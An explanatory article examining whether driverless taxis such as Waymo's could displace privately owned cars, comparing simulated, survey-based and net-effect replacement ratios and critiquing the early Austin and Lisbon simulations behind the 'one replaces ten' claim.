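# Whether driverless taxis could displace privately owned cars, and why estimates of how many cars each would replace are uncertain

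## What does it mean for a driverless taxi to replace private cars?

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel, and carries paying passengers on demand. A passenger orders one through a phone app, much as with Uber, and after the trip the car goes to its next customer. Academic papers that model such services usually call these cars "shared autonomous vehicles". Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers "highly automated" to "autonomous" because remote staff step in when a car cannot handle a situation.

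Operators and their investors hope that cheap driverless rides will persuade households to do without their own cars. They often express this hope as a replacement ratio, the number of private cars that one shared car supposedly makes unnecessary. "One robotaxi replaces ten cars" is a replacement ratio of ten. Researchers estimate these ratios in at least three quite different ways, which can give very different answers for the same service.

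### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American driverless taxi operator. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to a company filing to its California regulator. The best public count of its cars comes from recalls, because a company that recalls faulty driving software must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many vehicles carry it. NHTSA's letter on a June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists 3,871 vehicles. Two more recalls in November cover 4,488, apparently the entire fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Some of those may be test cars or cars in the depot, so the number carrying passengers on a given day is probably lower.

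Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which Waymo looks unlikely to meet with a few weeks of the year left.

Waymo's ridership grew faster than its fleet, at least until this spring. The company sold 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Since then it has said only that it provides more than half a million. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000, mostly because weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, though some of those miles are driven without a passenger. California's figures are firmer because the state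 publishes operators' ride counts. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, so California probably accounts for more than half of Waymo's rides.

Counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. Waymo announced its fourteenth city in September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas in November, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. Neighbouring cities can be counted as one service area or two, which may fully explain the difference. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis in the United States, though the Miami Herald noted in the spring that neither matched Waymo's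 scale.

The main operators in China are the search company Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, and the younger firms Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported that Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the level Waymo had reached that April. Baidu's figure is now more than a year old, and ridership in this industry can double in a year.

None of these services covers everything a private car can do, and Waymo's became more limited in November 2026, when the company suspended freeway rides. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 5 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles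 barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Neither the state nor the company has given an end date, but California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

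This was the second such stop in a year. Waymo first sold freeway trips to Californians in November 2025, paused them nationwide after similar incidents in May, and began to bring them back in late July, as Sataua recounts. The company's recall papers list eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had. Surface-street service continues, but a trip across Los Angeles can be very different without freeways, and commuters who own cars did not have to deal with these pauses.

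### Why idle cars suggest sharing

The case for replacement starts from how little a private car is driven. A car that covers 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour, which is roughly typical of American use, is in motion for 400 of the year's 8,760 hours, or under 5% of the time. The rest of the time it is parked and losing value, while its owner pays for insurance and perhaps for parking.

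One car could do the work of almost 22 if all that driving could be scheduled back to back, but people want to travel at the same hours, and a shared car has to drive empty between passengers. That still leaves a lot of room between one and 22, and a robotaxi can use more of it than a human-driven taxi because it has no driver who needs to sleep. Waymo's cars already average about sixteen paid rides a day each, based on half a million weekly rides divided across the whole fleet.

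Owners may not regard a car's idle hours as waste, because a parked car is available at once and some people are plainly willing to pay for that. The idle-car arithmetic estimates how many cars a town could manage with, not how many its residents would choose to keep. Most of the disagreement over replacement ratios comes from confusing these two numbers.

### One town, three ratios

Take an invented town, Alderby, which had 5,000 private cars two years ago, when a company brought in 100 robotaxis.

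A modeller has a record of the car trips that residents of Alderby make on an ordinary weekday. She assigns the trips of 1,000 private cars to a simulated shared fleet. Her program sends the nearest free vehicle to each request, and she adds vehicles until nobody waits more than ten minutes. She needs 100 vehicles, or one for every ten private cars. This is a *simulated ratio*, a replacement ratio from a computer model that assigns existing trips to a shared fleet and counts the cars needed. The modeller has assumed that the owners would make all the same journeys in shared vehicles and then get rid of their own cars, though nobody in Alderby has changed how they travel. Her ratio shows how few vehicles could carry the owners if they did.

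A second researcher surveys 600 of Alderby's 3,000 regular robotaxi riders, who all come from different households. Forty say that their household sold a car because of the service. Sixty say that they would have bought a car if the service had not existed, which researchers call an *avoided purchase*. He multiplies by five to cover all 3,000 riders and gets 200 cars sold and 300 never bought. That makes 500 cars for 100 robotaxis, or five cars per robotaxi. This is a *survey ratio*, meaning one based on users' reports of cars they sold or did not buy because of a shared service. If he left out avoided purchases and counted only the cars sold, the ratio would be two.

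An economist looks at car registrations instead. Alderby now has 5,100 private cars, up from 5,000 before the robotaxis came, but the town has been growing, so the increase doesn't mean that the robotaxis replaced none. A neighbouring town that also began with 5,000 cars, and grew at about the same pace without robotaxis, now has 5,250. If the neighbour is a fair guide to what would have happened in Alderby, the service has left Alderby with 150 fewer private cars than it would otherwise have had, or 1.5 for each robotaxi. The *net effect on ownership* is this difference between the cars an area has with the service and the cars it would have had without it. Whether to count the robotaxis themselves as cars is a matter of convention. If they are counted, Alderby has only 50 fewer cars than it would have had.

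So one service yields ten, five and 1.5, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

The figure drops from ten to five because most people whose trips a robotaxi could carry have kept their cars. The drop from five to 1.5 is harder to explain, because the riders in the survey answered honestly. Since the town is invented, we can know what its households would have done without robotaxis. Of the 200 cars they sold, 110 would have gone anyway, for example because a driver retired, somebody moved closer to work, or an old car failed its inspection. Of the 300 avoided purchases, 240 were cars that people had considered but would never have bought. That leaves 90 sales and 60 avoided purchases, which add up to the economist's 150. Part of the problem is self-selection, meaning that people who join a service already differ from those who do not. Someone who is thinking of living without a car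 has more reason than most to sign up for robotaxis, and will then sincerely credit them for the decision.

A small error in the comparison with the neighbouring town can change the net effect a lot, so I don't think the net effect is simply the right number and the other two bad attempts at it. Suppose a new employer in that town added 50 cars there, for reasons unrelated to Alderby. The economist should then have compared Alderby with 5,200 cars, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to one. An error of 1% in the comparison reduces the estimate by a third. Measurement is much harder in a real city. Even if each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles replaced ten private cars, the total would be about 45,000, in a country with more than 250 million. Changes in petrol prices, interest rates or rents could easily hide an effect of that size. The net effect is what a city planner or carmaker would most like to know,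 but it is also the hardest of the three to observe while fleets are small.

### What a household gives up

All three ratios count cars, and a car can drop out of the count in more than one way. Some of these ways require much more of a robotaxi service than others.

A household that gives up its only car needs driverless taxis, together with buses, rentals and lifts from friends, to cover every journey it makes, including five a.m. airport runs and visits to relatives outside the service area. It also has to put up with interruptions. In November 2026, a Bay Area family without a car would have lost robotaxi rides on freeways on the 11th. From the 23rd it would have had no robotaxis at all for about two days, because storms led Waymo to pause service. FutureSearch mentions this pause among the company's recent setbacks.

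Giving up a second car is a smaller step than giving up an only car. The remaining car still handles long and unusual trips, so the household needs robotaxis only when two people want to drive at once. If that happens three times a week, three rides a week may be enough. In a replacement ratio, this second car counts the same as another household's only car, but the household that gave it up still owns a car and keeps most of the habits that go with it. It is therefore a large jump from forecasting that households will give up second cars to forecasting that they will stop owning cars, even if the replacement ratio is sound.

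An avoided car purchase can't be observed directly, so the evidence for it is people's opinions of what they would have done without robotaxis. It may also be only a delay. If a couple would have bought a car this year but instead use robotaxis until their first child arrives, a researcher who surveys them now will count an avoided purchase, though they may own a car in three years.

Some households keep their cars but drive them less. Waymo lets teenagers in Nashville ride alone on an account linked to a parent's. In the company's announcement, a mother there says she no longer has to rearrange her plans to collect her son from school or a concert. This is a company testimonial, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but the pattern is easy to believe. If the family has a car, it has presumably kept it. The parent makes fewer trips and saves some fuel and wear, but still pays for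 insurance.

The three methods give different results for this family. A modeller who moves all of the family's trips to a shared fleet will count its car as gone. A survey researcher will record no car sold and no purchase avoided, and registration figures will not change either, although the car may last longer and the family may replace it later. Each of the son's journeys adds one to Waymo's weekly total, so ridership can keep rising for a long time in a city where the number of private cars stays about the same.

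## Why are car owners seen as the largest market for robotaxis?

The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) estimates that vehicles on American roads covered about 3.34 trillion miles in the year to June 2026, or 64 billion miles a week. The agency bases this estimate on data from more than 5,000 roadside counting stations. The total includes trucks and buses, but most of the traffic is private cars.

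Robotaxis account for hardly any of the miles driven in the US. In mid-2026 Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week, while El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 50 million a quarter, which is slightly less. The current number is probably nearer 6 million a week, based on FutureSearch's estimate of growth since the spring. Six million is roughly one in every 11,000 miles driven in the country, and four million would be one in 16,000. Total traffic in June 2026 was 2.6 billion miles higher than in June 2025, an increase nearly ten times the 270 million driverless miles Waymo had driven in its entire history.

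Adding Tesla barely changes this. Kothari reported the company's total on December 2 in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, but could not tell whether it included miles with a human supervisor. Even if none of those miles were supervised, Waymo drives that far in about two weeks.

Ride-hailing with human drivers is much bigger than all of this, but it makes up only a few per cent of driving in the largest American metropolitan areas, and less elsewhere.

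### The argument for a much larger market

A robotaxi operator that takes passengers only from Uber, Lyft and taxis will eventually run out of new customers. If its fares fell enough to compete with the cost of owning a car, it could also sell rides to people who now do all their own driving, and they account for most of the miles driven. Whether fares can fall that far depends on costs, but operators want to try because the market is so large. Each 1% of American traffic is about 33 billion miles a year, which would bring in $33 billion at a hypothetical fare of a dollar a mile.

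Someone who gives up a car is also a far better customer than someone who takes an occasional taxi. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, so a person who takes two a week travels about 440 miles a year. A typical private car covers roughly 11,000 miles a year, so an owner who moved all of that driving to robotaxis would travel as many miles in them as about 25 occasional riders.

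A larger fleet also shortens waits, because the nearest car is usually closer, and shorter waits attract more riders. The driving software costs roughly the same to write whether it runs in 4,000 cars or 400,000, so a company that has spent billions on it has a strong reason to expand its fleet.

Investors seem to have accepted at least part of this argument. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) compares this valuation with the accounts of Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. The division took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. At that rate its revenue is about $1.5 billion a year, so the backers valued Waymo at about 85 times the division's annual revenue. The multiple of Waymo's own revenue is higher, because the division includes other businesses.

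At a valuation of $126 billion, Waymo would need $6.3 billion in yearly profit to give investors a 5% return. If it made ten cents on every paid mile, an invented but not absurd margin, it would have to sell 63 billion miles a year. That is almost 2% of American traffic, and probably more paid miles than all the country's ride-hailing drivers cover today. Waymo could need fewer American miles if it earned a higher margin or made money abroad or by licensing its software, so the valuation doesn't prove that investors expect households to sell their cars. But the valuation would be hard to justify unless Waymo replaced many trips that people now make in their own cars.

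### One million cars and 55,000 robotaxis

Car owners can buy many robotaxi rides without giving up a car. In a metropolitan area with 1 million private cars, each driven 11,000 miles a year, the cars cover 11 billion miles in total. If robotaxis took over 20% of those miles, or 2.2 billion, and each robotaxi drove 40,000 paid miles a year, the area would need 55,000 robotaxis.

Waymo's cars now average a little less than 40,000 paid miles a year. Bloomberg counted more than 1,200 of them in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Hubbard's figures give 4.08 million California rides in the third quarter, or about 17 million miles with a passenger aboard. At that rate, 2,100 cars would each drive 33,000 paid miles a year. The real average is probably lower, because Bloomberg's counts are minimums. At 33,000 miles per car, the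 metropolitan area would need about 67,000 robotaxis rather than 55,000.

Robotaxis might not replace any private cars. Every owner might use them for one mile in five, such as trips to the airport or to dinner, and still keep a car. The area would then have 1 million private cars and 55,000 robotaxis, and the replacement ratio would be zero. Alternatively, 200,000 owners might switch completely and sell their cars while the other 800,000 changed nothing. The ratio would then be 200,000 divided by 55,000, or about 3.6. If owners sold only 100,000 cars, it would be about 1.8.

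The operators sell 2.2 billion miles in each of these cases, so at a dollar a mile they take in $2.2 billion whether the area loses 200,000 cars or none.

The ratio could exceed 3.6, which is calculated as if the cars people give up were driven as much as the average car. Households would more likely start with the car they use least. If those cars were driven only 5,500 miles a year each, the same 2.2 billion miles would be enough to replace 400,000 of them, and the ratio would rise to 7.3. In principle, the ratio could also fall below zero if new robotaxi riders came from buses and a few of them later bought cars, though that seems unlikely.

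Robotaxis would need lower fares or more convenient rides to win the same 20% of miles if people kept all their cars than if they gave some up. Someone who keeps a car has already paid for it and its insurance, so a robotaxi ride competes only with the energy and wear of one more trip, plus any parking at the destination. Someone deciding whether to own a car can compare the full yearly cost of owning one with the price of rides. Operators therefore do have a reason to care about ownership, because a household that has sold its car will keep buying rides on days when it would otherwise have driven.

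### Fewer cars, and perhaps just as many car sales

The number of private cars each robotaxi replaces matters more to carmakers than to robotaxi companies, but it doesn't predict car sales well. Sales also depend on how quickly cars wear out, and a robotaxi wears out much faster than a private car.

In the earlier case, 200,000 owners sell their cars and 55,000 robotaxis replace them. If every car lasts 200,000 miles, a private car driven 11,000 miles a year would last about 18 years, so keeping 200,000 of them on the road takes about 11,000 new cars a year. The robotaxis would carry riders the same total distance, but they would also drive empty between customers. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard. At that rate, each robotaxi would have to drive about 77,000 miles a year to carry riders for 40,000, and would wear out in two years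 and seven months. Replacing the fleet would take about 21,000 new cars a year. The area would have 145,000 fewer vehicles, but carmakers would sell nearly twice as many a year to this part of the market.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. If a robotaxi lasts 400,000 miles, because it is electric and a depot maintains it carefully, the fleet needs about 10,600 new cars a year, almost exactly what the private owners bought. If operators also cut empty driving to a fifth of all miles, the fleet needs roughly 6,900. Waymo's California cars already cover up to 63,000 miles a year each, based on Bloomberg's fleet counts, but companies have not run large robotaxi fleets long enough to know when they will have to scrap the cars. Operators may also retire working cars if newer sensors or computers make them obsolete.

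If cars wore out only from mileage, yearly sales would equal the miles driven divided by the miles a car lasts, regardless of fleet size. Private cars also age and rust while parked, so sharing could reduce sales by getting more miles out of each car before it has to be replaced. Empty driving would add miles and increase sales. Sharing could therefore still reduce sales, but by much less than a ratio of 3.6 suggests.

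The transition to robotaxis could be harder on carmakers than the period after it. Owners who give up a car normally sell it. If 200,000 owners in one area did so within a few years, the extra supply would lower used-car prices, and some people would buy those cars instead of new ones. Carmakers' new customers would be a few fleet companies that buy in bulk and can bargain for lower prices.

### Forecasts, and who made them

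The boldest forecasts came before anyone could order a driverless taxi. In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder and then president of Lyft, predicted in his essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025, and that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Lyft earns money when people ride instead of driving, and General Motors had invested $500 million in the company that January, partly to develop a network of self-driving cars with it. Neither prediction came true. In 2025 most households in nearly every large American city still had a car (New York had long been an exception), and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021.

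In a 2017 white paper from the think tank RethinkX, James Arbib and Tony Seba went further. They forecast that shared self-driving cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which they expected nationally around 2021. They assumed that a robotaxi would be four to ten times cheaper per mile than buying a new car. According to Changing Lanes' *There Will Still Be Private Cars in the Future* (2025), they also expected the country's fleet to shrink by 80% to 44 million vehicles by 2030, with 26 million automated vehicles doing most of the driving. They were not selling rides, but Arbib is an investor and Seba writes and lectures on technological disruption, so a startling forecast was good for their business.

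Those numbers imply a starting fleet of 220 million vehicles. With 18 million remaining outside the robotaxi fleet, each of the 26 million robotaxis would have replaced nearly eight vehicles. If trucks and buses account for a tenth of today's traffic and robotaxis take over 95% of the rest, each robotaxi would have to carry passengers for about 110,000 miles a year, unless strangers share rides on a large scale. That is more than three times what Waymo's California cars do.

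The ten-year period in RethinkX's forecast arguably has not started, because there has been no national approval and companies still seek permission state by state. But Arbib and Seba also gave a calendar date for the smaller fleet, and with four years left Americans still own more than 250 million cars. Changing Lanes blames the miss on mistaken assumptions about how attached people are to their cars. Its author had a book on automated driving to promote that year, though the book hardly makes a case for robotaxis. The attachment may be real, but it can't be the main reason the forecast has failed so far, because nobody has yet offered Americans rides at a quarter of the cost of a new car, let alone a tenth, and so nobody knows how many would have taken them.

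Most forecasts from the past two years are about more modest goals. In December 2025, when it was about to ask investors for money, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. Two months later, when it announced the $16 billion round, Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week. In November 2026, Sataua could still cite only the company's figure of "more than half a million" rides a week, so Waymo will almost certainly miss the target. Even a million rides a week, at 4.25 miles each, would be only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the country.

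Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robotaxi on the Road*, put the potential Chinese market at $35 billion in 2030 and $117 billion in 2035. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to companies. The firm says in the paper that it did not independently verify the data it used. The consultants estimate what share of China's ride-hailing fleet robotaxis could take over, then multiply that number of vehicles by the revenue each would earn. For 2035 the share is about 42%, or 3.7 million vehicles, which works out at nearly $32,000 a year each. The estimates include car owners only indirectly, through the growth the consultants expect in ride-hailing.

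The paper estimates an "addressable" market, meaning what customers might spend if regulation and the supply of cars set no limits. Its figure for 2026 is $11 billion, while China's leading operators together had several thousand robotaxis at the end of 2025, and 5,000 cars earning $32,000 each would bring in $160 million. The paper also relies on a survey of 462 riders, more than half of them early adopters. In the survey, 39% said they would switch to robotaxis from other kinds of transport, but the question grouped buses and subways with private cars, so the answers can't show how many car trips robotaxis would replace.

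A much more sceptical forecast for the United States appeared in June 2026, when Jinju Hong, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reported the views of "Matthew2312", a pseudonymous reader of the electric-car site CleanTechnica. This reader expects about 350,000 American robotaxis by 2035, or 500,000 if rides cost less than a dollar a mile, and thinks most people would keep their cars even at 70 cents. The forecast is weak evidence because nobody can check the reader's expertise or interests. Still, 350,000 robotaxis would be nearly 80 times Waymo's present fleet, and at 40,000 paid miles each a year they would carry only about 0.4% of current traffic. The business can therefore grow many times over before it makes much difference to the number of private cars.

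Matthew2312 also expects operators to buy fewer than 50,000 robotaxis a year. At that rate, a fleet of 350,000 would stay that size only if each car lasted about seven years, or about 440,000 miles at the mileage of Waymo's California cars. If the cars wear out sooner, either the fleet will be smaller or carmakers will sell more.

A robotaxi company has good commercial reasons to start where it will displace the fewest cars. In *Robotaxis and Their Long-Term Effect on Car Ownership* (2023), the consultancy L.E.K. Consulting expected fleets to open in dense city centres, because short trips close together keep the cars busy. People there often have no car to give up, as in central London. L.E.K. expected ownership to fall faster only once fleets reached the outskirts and suburbs, as households with two or more cars decided not to replace one of them. It gave no date, and said the timing would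 depend on cheaper technology, changes in habit and regulation.

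## Where does the claim that one shared car replaces about ten come from?

The number comes mostly from computer simulations that transport researchers published between 2013 and 2016, before any company was selling driverless rides to the public. Two of them probably did the most to establish the figure of about ten. In 2014, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin modelled an invented city and got nearly 12 private cars for each shared one. In 2015, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank at the OECD, modelled Lisbon and got a little under ten. Both ratios are simulated, like the modeller's in Alderby, and neither team modelled a household deciding whether to keep its car.

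### Building a fleet from a list of trips

In *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, Fagnant and Kockelman (2014) modeled an imaginary city loosely based on Austin. It was ten miles on each side and divided into 1,600 zones, each a quarter of a mile across.

Their program creates trips in every zone at five-minute intervals. The number of trips varies at random around a daily average, which ranges from 30 in the most central zones to nine at the city's corners. Their timing over the day follows a national survey of American travel habits. The program draws each trip's length, between one and 15 miles, from the same survey, and makes morning trips more likely to head towards the city centre. Later, 78% of travellers take a shared car home.

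The program then goes through the waiting travellers every five minutes and gives each one the nearest free car within five minutes' drive. Anybody left without a car goes to the front of the queue for the next round. After dropping off its passenger, a car becomes free again and can park anywhere until somebody needs it.

The program compares each two-mile block's share of the idle cars with its share of the requests expected in the next five minutes, and moves cars from blocks with too many to neighbouring blocks with too few. Three similar rules do the same over shorter distances. Together, these rules cut the average wait from about 41 seconds to 18, but they also increased empty driving, which added 10.7% to the distance travelled instead of 4.9%.

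Fagnant and Kockelman set the size of the fleet by starting the simulation with no cars and creating a new one on the spot whenever a traveller had waited ten minutes. Each new car stayed in service. They ran this start-up phase 20 times, took the average number of cars, 1,688, and then ran that fixed fleet for 100 simulated days. It carried 60,551 trips a day, and fewer than one traveller in 200 waited more than five minutes.

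That is better service than any taxi company offers, and the researchers thought a real operator would probably run fewer cars. They also simulated smaller fleets. With 1,400 cars, nearly 12% of travellers waited five minutes or more, and with 1,200 the average wait rose to four minutes. Using the same arithmetic as for the full fleet, each shared car would replace about 14 and 16.5 private cars, respectively. So even within one model of one city, the ratio depends on how long the modeller lets people wait.

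### How 60,551 trips became "nearly 12"

The simulation included no private cars. Fagnant and Kockelman afterwards estimated how many each shared car would replace, using two national averages. Licensed drivers in the US made 3.02 car trips a day, and households had 0.99 cars per licensed driver.

- 60,551 trips a day ÷ 3.02 trips per driver = about 20,050 drivers
- 20,050 drivers × 0.99 cars per driver = about 19,850 private cars
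- 19,850 private cars ÷ 1,688 shared cars = 11.8

The replacement ratio is the number of trips a shared car makes in a day divided by the number a private car makes. Each shared car made 35.9 trips a day and each private car makes 3.05 (3.02 ÷ 0.99), which again gives a ratio of 11.8. The total number of trips affects the ratio only through the size of the fleet. A ratio of ten means that each shared car makes about 30 trips a day, nearly twice the roughly 16 paid rides that Waymo's cars average.

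The 20,050 drivers appear only in this calculation. The program simulates trips that start in zones, and apart from return journeys, it does not link one trip to another. It does not model a person's travel over a week or a household's car ownership. To estimate how many cars the trips would replace, Fagnant and Kockelman had to treat the 60,551 trips as all the driving done by 20,050 people, who would then no longer need a car.

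The same trips could also belong to far more people. The shared fleet carries about 3.5% of the trips that people in the area used to drive, which implies roughly 1.73 million trips a day, or the driving of about 573,000 people. If each of them took a shared car for one trip in 29 and drove their own cars for the other 28, the simulation would still need 1,688 shared cars, but those would replace no private cars, as in the earlier case of owners who use robotaxis for one mile in five and keep their cars. Nothing in the model makes this explanation less likely than the first.

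Fagnant and Kockelman were fairly open that their estimate was rough. They gave it as around 11 in the abstract, nearly 12 in the results and 10 in the conclusions, where they added that a smaller fleet might replace 12 or 13 cars per shared car. They also noted that they had left out every trip longer than 15 miles, because most would leave the simulated city, and that shared cars might do less work if they had to make those trips. People without a car would need another way to make them.

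Their other main caveat concerned how heavily people already use their own cars. In a Seattle survey, 16% of newer household cars were on the road in the busiest five minutes of the day, against 12% nationally. If a third more private cars are in use at the peak, each shared car replaces fewer of them, and Fagnant and Kockelman put the ratio for a city like that at 8 or 9. Scaling 11.8 by 12/16 gives 8.8, a reduction of about a quarter. Rush hours also limit the ratio in other ways.

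### The same method on Austin's real roads

A year later Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal (2015), in *Operations of a Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for the Austin, Texas Market*, replaced the imaginary grid with Austin's actual road network and the regional planning agency's estimates of who travels where. They drew 100,000 of the region's 4.5 million daily trips at random and kept the 56,000 or so that began and ended inside a 12-by-24-mile rectangle. A shared fleet needed 1,977 cars to carry them, with each car averaging 28.5 trips. Using the same national averages, they estimated that each shared car would replace 9.3 private cars. The average wait was one minute.

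The figure fell from 11.8 to 9.3 because the trips were spread over nearly three times the area, real roads are less direct than a grid, and the cars moved more slowly. The conversion from trips to private cars did not change.

Fagnant and colleagues called their ratio "biased-high". They treated every trip as a former private car trip, though a few would have been taxi rides. They also left out travel beyond the rectangle. Of the trips that started inside it, 16% ended outside, or about three a week for a driver making three trips a day. They expected that households with several cars would probably give up one or more and keep at least one.

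That expectation changes the answer a lot. The 9.3 corresponds to about 18,500 private cars. If those cars all belonged to two-car households, and every household kept one for trips out of the area, the shared fleet could still make all the same journeys but would replace only 9,250 cars, lowering the ratio to 4.7. Other effects could raise the ratio. Households would probably give up their least-used cars first, so the team thought early shared cars might replace many private ones and later arrivals fewer. They concluded that a proper estimate would need a model of how people choose to travel and whether they own cars, and they did not have one.

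### Nine cars in ten in Lisbon

In the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), Luis Martínez and colleagues used a travel survey of Lisbon to reconstruct the roughly 1.2 million trips made inside the city on a weekday, each with an origin, a destination and a time. Then they removed every private car and bus from the model. The forum's corporate members paid for the project, and the tyre maker Michelin and the carmaker Nissan took part.

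This model uses fixed rules to assign how people travel. Anyone going less than a kilometre walks. Anyone with a metro station near both ends of the trip, and no more than one change of line, takes the metro. Everybody else takes a shared self-driving car, which has to arrive within five minutes. Passengers ride alone in some versions, while in others strangers with similar routes can ride together, as long as no passenger's journey takes more than 20% longer than the direct one. The team also ran versions with the metro closed, and versions in which half of the trips that would have gone to shared cars stayed in ordinary private ones.

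The baseline was 203,000 cars. The last column of the table shows the number of private cars removed per shared car, calculated here from the forum's fleet counts.

| Lisbon scenario | Shared cars | Private cars left | All cars, % of baseline | Car travel, % of baseline | Private cars removed per shared car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All switch, pooled, metro open | 21,120 | 0 | 10.4 | 106 | 9.6 |
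| All switch, pooled, metro closed | 25,917 | 0 | 12.8 | 122 | 7.8 |
| All switch, riding alone, metro open | 34,082 | 0 | 16.8 | 144 | 6.0 |
| All switch, riding alone, metro closed | 46,249 | 0 | 22.8 | 189 | 4.4 |
| Half switch, pooled, metro open | 10,900 | 147,767 | 78.2 | 130 | 5.1 |
| Half switch, riding alone, metro open | 18,358 | 148,050 | 82.0 | 151 | 3.0 |
| Half switch, pooled, metro closed | 13,265 | 194,537 | 102.4 | 160 | 0.6 |
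| Half switch, riding alone, metro closed | 22,887 | 194,275 | 107.0 | 191 | 0.4 |

The top row shows the famous result that a city could manage with a tenth of its cars. That result depends on complete adoption, strangers willing to ride together, and a metro that carries 22% of trips, up from 15%. Without pooled rides and the metro, the fleet is more than twice as large and each shared car replaces 4.4 private ones. Today's robotaxi passengers mostly ride alone or with people they know, so the rows without pooling are the better comparison. Letting passengers wait up to ten minutes instead of five shrank the fleet by 11%.

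Car travel rises in all eight versions because shared cars drive empty between passengers, pooled ones make detours, and both carry everyone who used to take the bus. Former bus riders account for about 30% of the distance driven when rides are pooled and nearly half when passengers ride alone. A city could therefore lose most of its cars and still have more traffic.

The team acknowledged leaving out fares and the cost of owning a car. They assumed that people would switch to shared cars rather than predicting whether they would.

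### When only half of the trips switch

The bottom four rows are the closest the Lisbon study comes to a transition, and their results are very different from the headline figure. The city still has about 80% as many cars as before if the metro is open, and more than before if it is closed.

The increase is easy to misread because "half" means half of all trips not taken by metro or on foot, including those of former bus passengers, rather than half of today's car trips. Some former bus passengers end up in private cars, joined by metro passengers if the metro closes. Private cars carried 48% of trips in the baseline. In the half-switch versions, they carry 35% with the metro open and 46% with it closed. The forum's result of 107% therefore mostly reflects the closure of both the buses and the metro, which would be an odd policy for a city introducing robotaxis.

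The private-car counts seem to have been calculated directly from these shares. If 203,000 cars made 48% of trips, 35% of trips would take about 148,000 cars and 46% would take about 194,500, which almost exactly match the forum's figures. The team apparently assumed that 27% fewer trips by private car would mean 27% fewer private cars. But owners might easily cut their driving by a quarter and keep every car, as many households with a second car or a season ticket do. In that case, even the ratio of 5.1 in the best half-switch version is too high, and 3.0 may be too high for robotaxis whose passengers ride alone.

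### A baseline made of parking spaces?

Every percentage in the Lisbon study depends on the 203,000 cars in the baseline, a number the forum never explains. Elsewhere in the study, it lists 153,000 parking spaces on Lisbon's streets and 50,000 off the street, which add up to exactly 203,000. This could be a coincidence, but the team more likely used the number of parking spaces as a stand-in for the number of cars. The study also estimates that at most 160,000 cars are parked in Lisbon at one time, which would leave more than a fifth of the spaces empty.

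Lisbon's residents own far fewer cars than that. The city had about 565,000 inhabitants and 217 cars per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 123,000 cars. The forum's own travel figures imply a similar number, around 127,000, since it puts baseline car travel at 3.8 million kilometres a day and says a private car covers about 30 kilometres a day.

With 123,000 cars as the baseline, each shared car in a pooled fleet with a metro replaces 5.8 private cars instead of 9.6. Without pooling or a metro, each replaces 2.7 instead of 4.4. In the best case, Lisbon could still do without more than 80% of its residents' cars.

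Counting only residents' cars may set the baseline too low, because some people who drive in from the suburbs also use their cars for trips within Lisbon during the day. Counting every car that parks in the city would set it too high. The simulated fleet carries only trips that begin and end inside the city, so a suburban commuter could well keep a car to get into Lisbon. The right baseline is probably somewhere in between, but the forum's data aren't enough to determine where.

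### From ten to thirty-six

A 2016 follow-up by the International Transport Forum produced a much higher ratio for the same city. This time, six-seat taxis offered pooled door-to-door rides, and minibuses with eight or 16 seats picked people up near their homes if they booked half an hour ahead. The city needed only 2.8% as many cars as before, or one for every 36. Eight companies took part in the project, including Google, Uber, Ford and Volvo.

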